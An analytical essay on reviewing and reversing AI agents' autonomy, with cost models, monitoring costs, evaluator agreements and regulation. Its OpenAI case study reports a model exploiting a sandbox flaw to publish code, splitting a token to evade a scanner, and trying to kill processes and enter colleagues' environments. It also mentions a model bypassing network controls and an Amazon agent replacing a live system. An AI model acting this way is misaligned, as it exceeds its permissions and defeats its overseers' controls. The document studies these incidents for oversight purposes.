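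At least one customer, the legal AI startup Legion LegalTech, sued the government on June 23 and claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion called Fable 5 "integral to building and operating its platform" in its complaint, as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The model had been available for three days. Software can come to depend on a new model quickly, but a company that wants a judge to lift an order also has reason to describe the harm as severe.

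Within 24 hours, the Chinese rival Zhipu announced a new model and presented the ban as evidence that international customers can't rely on American models, according to AI Central's *Investor and Informant*. A company that withdrew autonomy while its rivals did not could expect similar treatment. It is harder to tell how many customers switched, because Chinese models were already popular. Fortune (2026) reported on June 16 that they had filled the top four places the week before on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many models.

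The suspension is only weak evidence against lock-in. Gartner points out that the impact was limited because the model had been available for three days, which is too short a time for a company to reassign a department or for people to forget how to do their jobs. Customers also lost a model rather than autonomy, since an agent that moved to Opus 4.8 could keep all its permissions. The suspension corresponds to a first-month withdrawal in the switching-cost example, with a good substitute ready. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial is stronger evidence against lock-in, because the doctors had used the software for much longer before they gave it up.

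### When dependence is a sign of benefit

Dependence on AI is not in itself a reason to withdraw it, just as dependence on electricity isn't. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI lets them do that they couldn't do before. About 45% described doing familiar work faster, and 37% described work that had previously been beyond their reach. The less experienced Norwegian doctors also found more polyps with the software than without it. Developers and doctors who benefit in these ways would have good reason to resist losing the tool.

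This reply is right about many grants. If the refund grant saved $15,000 a month and caused $12,000 in harm, the company should keep it, even if withdrawing it would be cheap. But people who depend on a grant will resist losing it whether or not its benefit exceeds its harm. They may want to keep the monthly benefit or avoid the one-time cost of going back, and only the first is a reason to have made the grant. A reviewer can separate the two by asking whether the company would make the grant today if the old process were still in place. The company would not make it if the benefit were $10,000 and the harm $12,000.

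Users' own estimates are a poor measure of the benefit. METR warns that developers' reports of how much AI speeds them up can be quite unreliable, as its earlier study found. Choudhuri asked what AI had made possible, so we can learn little from the answers about its drawbacks. The company needs to compare measured results with and without the agent's autonomy, and the METR study suggests that this gets harder as people come to rely on AI.

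### How early a review must come

A review comes too late if the company would no longer act on a bad result. Suppose the cost of restoring the old process rises steadily from $6,000 in month 1 to $60,000 in month 24, about $2,350 a month. If managers will withdraw a grant only if doing so pays back within a year, they will accept a restoration cost of up to twelve times the monthly gain from withdrawing it.

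| Monthly gain from withdrawal | Highest acceptable restoration cost | Last month in which managers would withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $12,000 | Month 3 |
| $2,000 | $24,000 | Month 8 |
| $4,000 | $48,000 | Month 18 |

The company can still correct a very harmful grant after a year and a half, but one that does slightly more harm than good is locked in after three months. Small net harms also take longer to detect. If withdrawing the grant would lose the company $1,000 a month of business to a competitor, the grant is locked in at month 3 instead of month 8. A six-month sunset clause would therefore be early enough in the original example but too late for the same grant in a competitive market.

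Autonomy would probably become harder to withdraw in jumps, such as when the last experienced approver changes jobs, when engineers delete the approval screen or when the sales team promises customers instant refunds. A review should come before each of these changes, regardless of the review schedule. Keeping a manual fallback in working order would make the jumps smaller and give reviewers more time.

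The Polish doctors' detection rate fell within three months after the software was introduced. If that decline was real, a company whose safeguards rely on human judgment should hold its first review within three months. Most rare harms won't have appeared by then, so it will need later reviews too. Before the agent takes over refunds, the company should measure how well and how fast staff handle them on their own, while they are still willing and able to do the work.

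## What makes a launch reversible, and what happened when companies reversed one?

An early review is only useful if the company can act on the result. To reverse a launch, a company has to switch the feature off, and it may also have to restore the old process, undo what the agent did and recall information that has spread. Teams often call a launch reversible because they can do the first of these.

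Suppose that on a Monday in month 7 the support company discovers that a fraudster used its agent to steal $20,000 over the weekend. He changed the payment details on 40 customers' accounts and had the agent pay him a $500 refund on each. He also got the agent to send him three customers' order histories.

| What the company has to do | In this case | How far it can succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the feature off | Block the agent's refunds and account edits | Completely, within minutes |
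| Restore the old process | Have staff approve refunds again | Completely, if it still has the staff |
| Undo past actions | Correct 40 accounts and recover $20,000 | The accounts fully, the money perhaps in part |
| Recall information | Get three order histories back | Hardly at all, since he can keep copies |

The support company could withdraw the grant and restore the earlier way of working by Monday afternoon. That is enough to make the launch reversible, even though the company might never recover most of the $20,000. If a team writes only "reversible" on a launch form, reviewers can't tell which of the four tasks it could carry out.

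### What to prepare before launch

The company can prepare for a reversal in six ways, shown here for launch 4, which raised the refund limit from $50 to $500.

| Preparation | For the refund limit | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Tested off-switch | One setting returns the limit to $50, and someone on call can use it at any hour | Switching the feature off |
| Staged release | The agent pays larger refunds in 5% of conversations at first | Leaving less to undo or recall |
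| Staffed manual fallback | Two named employees approve some refunds every week | Restoring the old process |
| Action log | The amount and destination of each refund, and the messages that led to it | Undoing past actions and tracing information |
| Withdrawal triggers | The limit returns to $50 after one redirected refund | Switching off in time |
| Rehearsals | The company withdraws the permission for a day each term | Finding out whether the other five work |

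None of these brings information back. The company can only keep the agent away from data it doesn't need, or wait an hour before sending messages that contain personal details so that somebody can stop them.

AWS's *OPS06-BP03 Employ safe deployment strategies* lists several methods of staged release, including feature flags (settings that turn a feature on or off) and canary releases (which start with a small part of the service). Releasing in stages limits the damage from a fault, but only if the team waits long enough between stages and looks for signs of trouble. As Brooker (2022) points out, it doesn't make a fault less likely.

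How long a stage should last depends on how often the agent uses the permission. If the company pays 2,000 refunds a month, a 5% stage covers 100 of them. A fault that affects one refund in 100 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in that month, but a fault that affects one in 1,000 has only about a 10% chance. To be 95% sure of seeing the more common fault, the company needs about 300 refunds, which takes three months at 5% or about 18 days at 25%. Brooker notes that staged release assumes problems become visible before the wait ends, but a customer may take weeks to notice that a refund went to someone else, so the company also has to allow for that delay.

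The off-switch needs its own test. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* warns that two versions of a program can each work well, yet switching between them can cause errors. Suppose the agent starts to label orders "refund promised" once it can pay larger refunds. When the company withdraws the permission, staff go back to an older screen that doesn't recognize the label, and those customers never get their money. The company can avoid this by updating the staff's screen before the agent starts to use the label.

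AWS's *OPS06-BP04 Automate testing and rollback* recommends that software start a rollback automatically when conditions the team defined in advance are met. For the refund limit, these could be a redirected refund or errors in more than 2% of a random sample. If the company settles the conditions before launch, it doesn't have to debate them mid-incident with the head of payments, who may be defending her own project. Some triggers will be false alarms, but if staff already approve some refunds every week, a false alarm causes little more than a slow day, so the company can use sensitive triggers.

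The amount of cleanup work depends on the logs. If they record where each refund went, the company can pick out the 40 bad ones. Otherwise it has to check every refund made since the earliest date the fraud could have begun. Whoever is on call also needs instructions. AWS's *Implement change* recommends runbooks, which are predefined procedures for tasks such as deployment. A rehearsal can show whether a tired person could follow one at night.

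### Paying to keep options open

These preparations cost money, and most launches will never need them. The case for paying anyway comes from economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area when the development is irreversible and better information about its costs and benefits will arrive later. They showed that even a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk should count the lost chance to act on that information as a cost of developing now.

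David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that society can easily change a new technology early on but can't yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are apparent, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He recommended choosing options that remain easy to correct.

Suppose a launch has an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of losing 60, in thousands of dollars. Its expected value is

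0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4

so the company shouldn't launch. If it spends 1 on preparations that would cut the loss to 15, the expected value becomes

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 − 1 = +4

and the launch is worth making, although it is just as likely to fail as before. The company could spend up to 5 on these preparations before the launch became worse than doing nothing.

The result depends on the reversal working, which requires the company to notice the problem soon enough. If the reversal works with probability q, and the company otherwise loses the full 60, the expected value is 9q − 5, so the company should launch only if q is above about 56%. An off-switch that nobody has tried may not be that reliable. The loss of 15 after a successful reversal will also rise as people come to depend on the agent. Once it reaches 35, the expected value is zero even if the reversal always works, so the company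 should repeat the calculation at each renewal.

### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

In 2026, OpenAI paused its staff's access to a model designed to work unaided for very long periods, because the model had misbehaved in ways that earlier tests missed. OpenAI describes two of the incidents.

In one, the model took part in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which called for a public submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its sandbox, the closed environment it ran in, should have blocked the submission. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a vulnerability, found one and posted its code.

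In the other, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a piece of text that works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and joined them only when the program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole token. It told the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

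During the pause, OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It trained the model to retain instructions better over long sessions, since losing them was one cause of the failures. It built a monitor that follows each whole session and can pause it and alert the user. It also made the model's actions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI tested the monitoring by replaying, with the new safeguards on, a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The misses included a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, which had no effect only because it timed out. The model also tried and failed to get into other employees' computing environments. "Low severity" seems to describe the outcomes fairly, but it is a less accurate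 description of what the model attempted.

OpenAI acknowledges that the model didn't always attempt the same thing in the replay, because the model behaves somewhat randomly and OpenAI couldn't reconstruct each environment perfectly. A replay without failures could therefore mean that the safeguards worked or that there was nothing to catch. OpenAI also gives no counts. It designed the safeguards in response to failures like these, so the replay is better evidence that old problems won't recur than that the monitor will catch new ones.

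OpenAI then restored limited internal access. On July 20, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has been adjusting it to interrupt users less. These adjustments are reasonable, but each one gives the AI a little more autonomy, so OpenAI should compare the total autonomy with what the version that passed the replay allowed.

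OpenAI's reversal is still one of the better examples. The company limited access from the start, watched what happened, withdrew access, and restored it only after a test. It was also an easy case, because the users were OpenAI's own staff and no customer had built anything on the model.

### The submission that OpenAI couldn't take back

OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other contestants had already read it. The model had found a better way to lower the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each training step. According to OpenAI, six successive record-breaking submissions cite the model's work, and together they cut the record from 3,030 steps to 2,890.

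One of the six came from another company's AI. Prime Intellect, an AI research company, was testing whether coding agents could do research on their own. One of its agents, running on Anthropic's Opus 4.7, saw OpenAI's submission, used the idea and credited it. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) confirms that the agents could read the contest's current submissions, and reports that Opus reached 2,930 steps against a human record of 2,990. Both figures are on OpenAI's list. Prime Intellect published them on May 14, more than two months before OpenAI described the incident.

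Pausing the model did nothing about any of this. The code was harmless and probably useful, so nobody had a reason to want it back. But if the model had posted customers' records, closing the submission would not have retrieved those either. A reviewer deciding whether an agent may publish or send things should consider how far they could spread before anyone noticed. Material posted to a public contest that several AI agents are watching may spread within a few hours.

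### Amazon's response to its March 2026 outages

Amazon's case is harder to interpret because the company and the press disagree about what it reversed. Neither disputes that Amazon's retail site had several outages in early March 2026, or that its retail technology teams discussed them at a weekly meeting on March 10.

The figures come from internal documents that Business Insider obtained. NDTV, relaying that report, says an incident on March 2 led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders after customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. An outage on March 5 led to 6.3 million lost orders. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the outage lasted six hours.

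Three separate matters are easy to run together.

| | What journalists reported | What Amazon says |
|---|---|---|
| AI's role | The Financial Times: a briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes, among other factors | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| Sign-off rule | The Financial Times: junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes | There is no such rule |
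| 90-day reset | Business Insider: stricter checks on about 335 critical systems | Its published correction doesn't mention a reset |

Amazon says an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It calls the cause unrelated to AI and blames its own systems for letting one user's error spread too far. It also says the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims, but doesn't specify which. According to Roytburg, the newspaper had seen two versions of a document for the meeting, and someone had deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes from the later one. Amazon may have been hiding an embarrassing finding or removing a wrong one.

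Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, mocks Amazon's defense, but he and the company agree that the safeguards were too weak to stop one person acting on bad information from causing widespread damage. Staged release addresses that fault whether the bad information comes from an AI tool or the wiki.

The sign-off rule, if it existed, would be a clear case of a company restoring a human check. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relays the Financial Times' account and notes that Amazon had always had code reviews, so only the specific approval for AI-assisted work was new. Amazon denied the rule to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, and in its correction called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false. Because the leaked email and the denial conflict, nobody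 outside the company can be sure whether the rule took effect. The email may have described a plan that Amazon dropped.

The reset doesn't depend on who is right about the sign-off rule. NDTV reports that engineers working on the critical systems had to have two people review each change, use an internal tool for documentation and approval, and pass automated reliability checks. The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages* adds that the systems' owners and senior managers were to audit all changes to live code in their organizations. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both the reset and Amazon's denials. The reset and the denials are compatible because the reported checks apply to any change to a critical system, while Amazon denies only that it has new approval rules for AI tools.

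A broad rule also fits the reported causes better. According to the documents NDTV cites, the March 5 outage followed a change that someone deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. It led to more than 50 times as many lost orders as the March 2 incident, which the documents partly attributed to an AI tool. A sign-off rule that covered only AI-assisted changes might not have prevented the larger outage.

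The reset was temporary, so the restriction, rather than the autonomy, would expire unless someone extended it. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, wrote that Amazon would meanwhile invest in more durable safeguards, but the restriction would still expire if they were late. A company that restricts autonomy for 90 days should require evidence before it lifts the restriction, as OpenAI did with its replay.

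Two reviews for each change will also take longer with fewer experienced engineers. Roytburg reports that Amazon had laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October and 16,000 in January. Amazon denies that the cuts made disruptions more common, according to the Indian Express.

Amazon did confirm restoring a check in an earlier, separate case. In December 2025, its coding agent Kiro removed and replaced part of a live system at AWS, which interrupted a tool that customers use to track their costs. Quinn reports that Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and said it had introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

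### Does calling a launch reversible lower scrutiny?

Reviewers who believe they can undo a launch have less reason to examine it closely. OpenAI concluded from its own case that no set of tests can anticipate every behavior, so companies need both testing and the ability to roll back. A team in a hurry could easily treat the ability to roll back as permission to skimp on testing. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with AI launches.

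In the earlier example, a reversible launch that fails with probability p has an expected value of 9 − 25p, which is +4 when p is 20% and zero when p is 36%. The company would therefore gain nothing from what it spent on reversibility if reviewers relaxed so much that failures became nearly twice as common.

Reversibility also lets AI systems accumulate autonomy faster, even when reviewers stay careful. A company that would otherwise have rejected every launch like the one in the example might approve twelve in a year if it prepares to reverse them. The total expected value is then +48, but there is a 93% chance that at least one launch fails, and the average number of failures is 2.4, so the company has to be ready to reverse launches routinely.

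Reversibility is still a good idea, but it should not make a launch's review easier. On the launch form, the team should state separately how it would switch the grant off, restore the old process, undo the agent's actions and limit the spread of information, with the date of the last rehearsal. A reversible grant also should not count for fewer points under an autonomy budget. The estimate of its expected harm should already allow for the chance of reversing it, so reducing its points would count the same benefit twice. If reversible grants counted for only half their points, the support company could approve 100 points' worth under its 50-point cap, and expected monthly harm could reach $20,000 instead of $15,000.

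### Reversible one at a time

A company may be able to reverse any one of its launches but not all of them together. Suppose the support company has 130 spare staff hours a month, and taking back four of the agent's permissions would need the following.

| Permission | Staff hours a month |
|---|---|
| Refunds above $50 | 60 |
| Account edits | 40 |
| Disputes | 80 |
| Overnight replies | 120 |
| Total | 300 |

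The company can take back any one of these permissions, so each team can truthfully call its launch reversible. It could also take back refunds and edits together, which would require 100 hours. But it can't take back overnight replies along with any other permission, and taking back all four would require more than twice the hours it has. The four permissions share one model, so a newly discovered trick that works on refunds may also work on disputes, and the company is most likely to need all four fallbacks in the same week.

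The fallbacks can depend on one another too. If the staff who take over disputes rely on summaries that the agent writes from customers' accounts, they will work much more slowly once the agent loses access to those accounts. If the company can switch twelve grants on and off separately, there are 4,096 possible combinations. Turning off one grant at a time tests only twelve of them, plus the state with everything on.

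It only needs to practice going back to a few earlier states that it knows worked, such as the fixed baseline and the version that passed the last full review. At the support company's baseline, staff check every reply. With 20,000 conversations every four weeks, that is about 1,000 replies each working day, which takes 50 hours of staff time at three minutes a reply. The 130 spare hours would last less than three days. The company would have to decide beforehand which customers could wait, or stop granting autonomy until it had enough staff to return to the baseline.

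## Can one company adopt these reviews alone, or must the whole industry?

If the support company stops granting autonomy until it has enough staff to return to its baseline, a rival that keeps granting it may win some of its customers. Whether the company can afford to be cautious alone depends on how much the reviews cost, how much business it loses to the rival, and how much it saves by avoiding incidents.

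### The payoff table

Suppose companies A and B sell similar agents, and each can either hold full reviews and act on them or hold no reviews. Reviewing costs a company *r* a year. It also delays or blocks some grants of autonomy, so if only one company reviews, customers worth *s* a year in profit move to the other. A company that reviews avoids incidents that would have cost it *a* per year. The table shows each company's yearly result compared with a market in which neither reviews.

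| | B reviews | B doesn't review |
|---|---|---|
| A reviews | A: a − r, B: a − r | A: a − r − s, B: s |
| A doesn't review | A: s, B: a − r − s | A: 0, B: 0 |

A does better by reviewing if a is greater than r + s, whatever B does. If r is $20,000 and s is $30,000, there are three possibilities.

| Incident cost avoided (a) | Result of reviewing alone | Result for each if both review | What the companies do |
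|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | +$10,000 | +$40,000 | Both review without any agreement |
| $40,000 | −$10,000 | +$20,000 | Neither reviews, though both would gain if both did |
| $15,000 | −$35,000 | −$5,000 | Neither reviews, and an agreement wouldn't help |

The companies need to coordinate only when a is between r and r + s, here between $20,000 and $50,000. In that range, they face the same trap as in the competitive ratchet, except that it stops them from starting reviews rather than from withdrawing a grant of autonomy.

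The third row can still be bad for everyone else. If the reviews would also save customers $30,000 a year, they would prevent $45,000 of harm at a cost of $20,000. A and B wouldn't agree to adopt them, because both would be worse off. A law could get the reviews adopted by requiring them or by making the companies pay for the harm to customers.

### What monitoring costs OpenAI

These figures are invented, and companies rarely publish real ones. One exception is OpenAI's August 2026 estimate that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the models being monitored. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

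At the time, OpenAI required this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, on models at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. The 20% is therefore a share of monitored inference only, although eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes it as a fifth of a computing cluster. If monitored inference made up 30% of a company's computing, the monitoring would add 6% to the total. OpenAI says the added computing varies substantially between workloads.

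OpenAI has since widened the coverage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company now monitors frontier models in most internal and external deployments. The total cost has probably risen, even if the rate has not.

If the support agent used $0.20 of computing per conversation, monitoring at the same rate would add 4 cents. At 20,000 conversations every four weeks, that is about $10,400 a year, roughly half of the $20,000 in the example. A customer-service agent may need cheaper monitoring than a model that can break into computer systems. But monitoring only catches bad actions, so people still have to decide which permissions the agent should have, and their time also costs money.

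Delay may cost a company more than computing does. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got around its network controls on September 20. In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a new model by at least six weeks. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Business lost through such delays is part of s in the payoff table, but neither company has put a figure on it. Both delays affected training, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of delaying a new permission in a product.

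### Customers who pay for assurance

Some customers may prefer a company that reviews. If their business is worth $15,000 a year, the net loss from reviewing alone falls from $30,000 to $15,000. In the middle row of the example, the company and its rival would then each gain $5,000 by reviewing alone, so neither would need an agreement.

This works only if customers can tell whether a company really held a review or only claimed to. If they can't, the rival can make the same claim and keep those customers without reviewing anything. An outside evaluator that can publish unwelcome findings is therefore valuable commercially as well as for safety.

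### Incidents that hurt every company

An incident at one company can also damage its competitors, for instance by making customers distrust all AI agents. This shared damage gives companies more reason to agree on reviews, but no more reason to start them alone. Suppose each company's reviews save the other $15,000 a year by preventing such damage. In the middle row, each company's gain when both review rises from $20,000 to $35,000, but a company that reviews alone still loses $10,000 because the extra benefit goes to its rival. In the bottom row, where an agreement was pointless before, each company would now gain $10,000 from one.

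The attack on Hugging Face had effects of this kind. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that it shook the whole field, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI then promised to bring in outside evaluators. But OpenAI bore some costs alone. California sued the company in November and cited 80 incidents as showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit against one company raises that company's a, which gives it more reason to review alone.

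### Rivals who can't see each other's reviews

Even if both companies agree to review, each could gain by secretly skipping its own reviews. In the middle row, a company that skips gets $30,000 a year instead of $20,000 until its rival finds out. If both then stop reviewing and get nothing, skipping is more profitable only if it stays secret for more than two-thirds of the time the companies expect to compete, such as more than eight of twelve quarters. Quick detection therefore makes the agreement stable, but a company that can't see its rival's reviews has little reason to trust the agreement.

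OpenAI described this problem after its own pause, saying it had accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report.

A shared evaluator could help. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI within the same four weeks. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The pilot covered the risk that agents used inside the companies would act against their developers' intentions, not what products are permitted to do. Still, it shows that four competitors can accept the same outside reviewer at the same time.

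Trade secrets make this harder. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which carries Reuters reporting, says companies feared that evaluators' staff would take proprietary information to rivals. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one laboratory from also working at another. That would protect secrets but make it harder to compare how thorough two companies' reviews are.

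### How promises to pause changed

Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities in its models, but it softened that language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. Under the revised policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This matches the prediction in the middle row that a company expecting to lose by acting alone will make its promise depend on what its rivals do.

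Anthropic had loosened a commitment before. In 2023, it promised to define its fourth level of safety requirements by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that a model had reached the third level without the full definition. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one set capability thresholds for the fourth level. But the original promise also covered the warning signs that tests should look for, which the newer policy left out.

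Anthropic has slowed down even with weaker promises. It chose the six-week delay in November and said it did so independently of any security incident. But customers and rivals can't plan around such restraint, because the company can decide differently next time.

### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

OpenAI put a similar condition into its safety policy from the start of the current version. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then adjust only if

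- it judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

These are real limits, and the public acknowledgment would show outsiders when OpenAI had used the clause. But the clause has the same weakness as incremental approval. Once a rival has released a dangerous system, the overall risk is already higher, so loosening safeguards further adds less to it. The reference point moves with the least careful developer. If several companies adopted the same clause, each could keep its safeguards slightly stronger than that developer's and still end up with much weaker ones than it began with.

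The framework also shows that a company can follow a policy about capability faithfully and never add up the autonomy it has granted. The framework applies to incremental updates that bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", and to changes in deployment that make an earlier report no longer reasonably applicable. Raising a refund limit from $50 to $500 doesn't make a model more capable, and twelve such changes might each leave the old report looking applicable. OpenAI can hardly be blamed for this, since the policy deals with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths, not mistaken refunds.

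### What became of the September pledges

In September 2026, the leaders of the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. In an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories soon asked all frontier companies to do the same. The signatories wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depended on their findings.

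The companies then had to agree on terms with the evaluators. According to The Indian Express, on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to protect confidential information, not approve whole reports. Within days, the talks with Anthropic had progressed.

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started work with employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of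 these agreements.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR, with SecureBio and Accenture's AI business Faculty on more limited terms | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Size or length | Six METR staff | Six Apollo staff for four months; Transluce for six weeks |
| Access | For METR, roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Different for each assessment, with limits on which employees evaluators may talk to |
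| Publication | No veto over METR's findings; narrow redactions that METR can challenge publicly | OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable |

Anthropic has come closer to its pledge than OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

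Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's promise. He also points out that OpenAI linked the program to the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence and didn't mention the stronger September pledge. This resembles resetting a baseline, because the program looks complete when compared with the accord instead of the promise.

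Funding is another weak point, because even an honest evaluator will find it harder to be harsh about a client it hopes to keep. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

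By December 2026 the pledges had produced more outside scrutiny than in August, though the companies had largely negotiated the terms themselves. The evaluators mostly study models, training and monitoring. Apollo will also study how models behave when OpenAI's staff use them, which is closer to a review of autonomy in practice. None of the published plans has an evaluator list everything a product is now allowed to do and compare that list with a fixed baseline.

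### What the laws and the accord ask for

Laws could require that comparison of everyone, but the main ones regulate something else.

| Instrument | What it asks for | Does it require a review of accumulated autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, reviewed yearly; a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model; assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | No. It covers models, documents and procedures, though the internal-use assessments could include autonomy |
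| New York's RAISE Act | Similar frameworks, and faster reporting of safety incidents | No. It covers documents and procedures |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits | Only if the framework being audited covers it |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documents; for models with systemic risk, also evaluations, risk reduction and incident reports | Not as such. It covers models, and autonomy is one factor in their risk |
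| White House accord | Work with outside auditors or evaluators | No. It covers safety controls, and it is voluntary |

California's strongest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train the largest models. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The support company's redirected refunds fall far below that threshold. A developer that lets its own agents do more and more research unsupervised is more likely to create such a risk, and its assessments of internal use should describe that increase in autonomy. But the law doesn't require it to compare today's permissions with those at an earlier date.

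An annual audit, as in Illinois, would set a deadline that a busy company can't postpone. But if the developer's framework requires only that a committee approve each launch, the auditor can confirm that twelve launches were approved without asking whether the total autonomy granted is acceptable. The audit would be much more useful if the framework also required a register of autonomy grants and a fixed baseline.

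The EU's law comes closest to mentioning the problem. Its preamble lists a model's autonomy and access to tools among the things that influence systemic risk, and providers of the riskiest models must assess and reduce that risk. But a company that builds a support agent on another provider's model decides on the refund limit, the night shift and the sub-agents, and the provider, who has these duties, may know nothing about those decisions.

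The FDA's rule on medical devices is a better model for a law about accumulated autonomy than any of the five. The rule requires manufacturers to compare each change with the last version the agency cleared.

### The case for common rules

A common rule removes s from the payoff table, at least among the companies it covers. In the middle row, this turns a loss of $10,000 into a gain of $20,000 without either company having to trust the other. The rule can also set the same test for everyone, so that customers can compare results, and give evaluators access that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill.

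The companies themselves now make this argument. On November 30, Amodei asked Congress for binding law, including mandatory risk assessments, embedded evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successors. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared standards. La Notizia's *Superintelligenza, OpenAI chiede limiti alle capacità dell'IA* contrasts the two positions as mandatory regulation and coordination among laboratories. OpenAI says it wants shared standards so that companies that take more precautions are not at a disadvantage, according to InfoCom.

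Given the payoff table, binding law would work better than a voluntary shared standard, because each company could still gain by leaving the standard. Huamani and Chan (2026) note in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that competition, profit and opposition from President Trump all stand in the way of a coordinated slowdown. Voluntary standards may be the most that companies can get quickly, and a later law could adopt them.

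### The case against

A rule that set the same numbers for every company would fit some products badly. A review every six months may come too late for an agent that pays refunds and be needlessly frequent for one that arranges meetings. A common cap on autonomy would be worse, because each company estimates its own expected harm, so 10 points at one company would not mean the same as 10 points at another. A rule can avoid these problems by requiring every company to choose and justify its own baseline, cap and review date.

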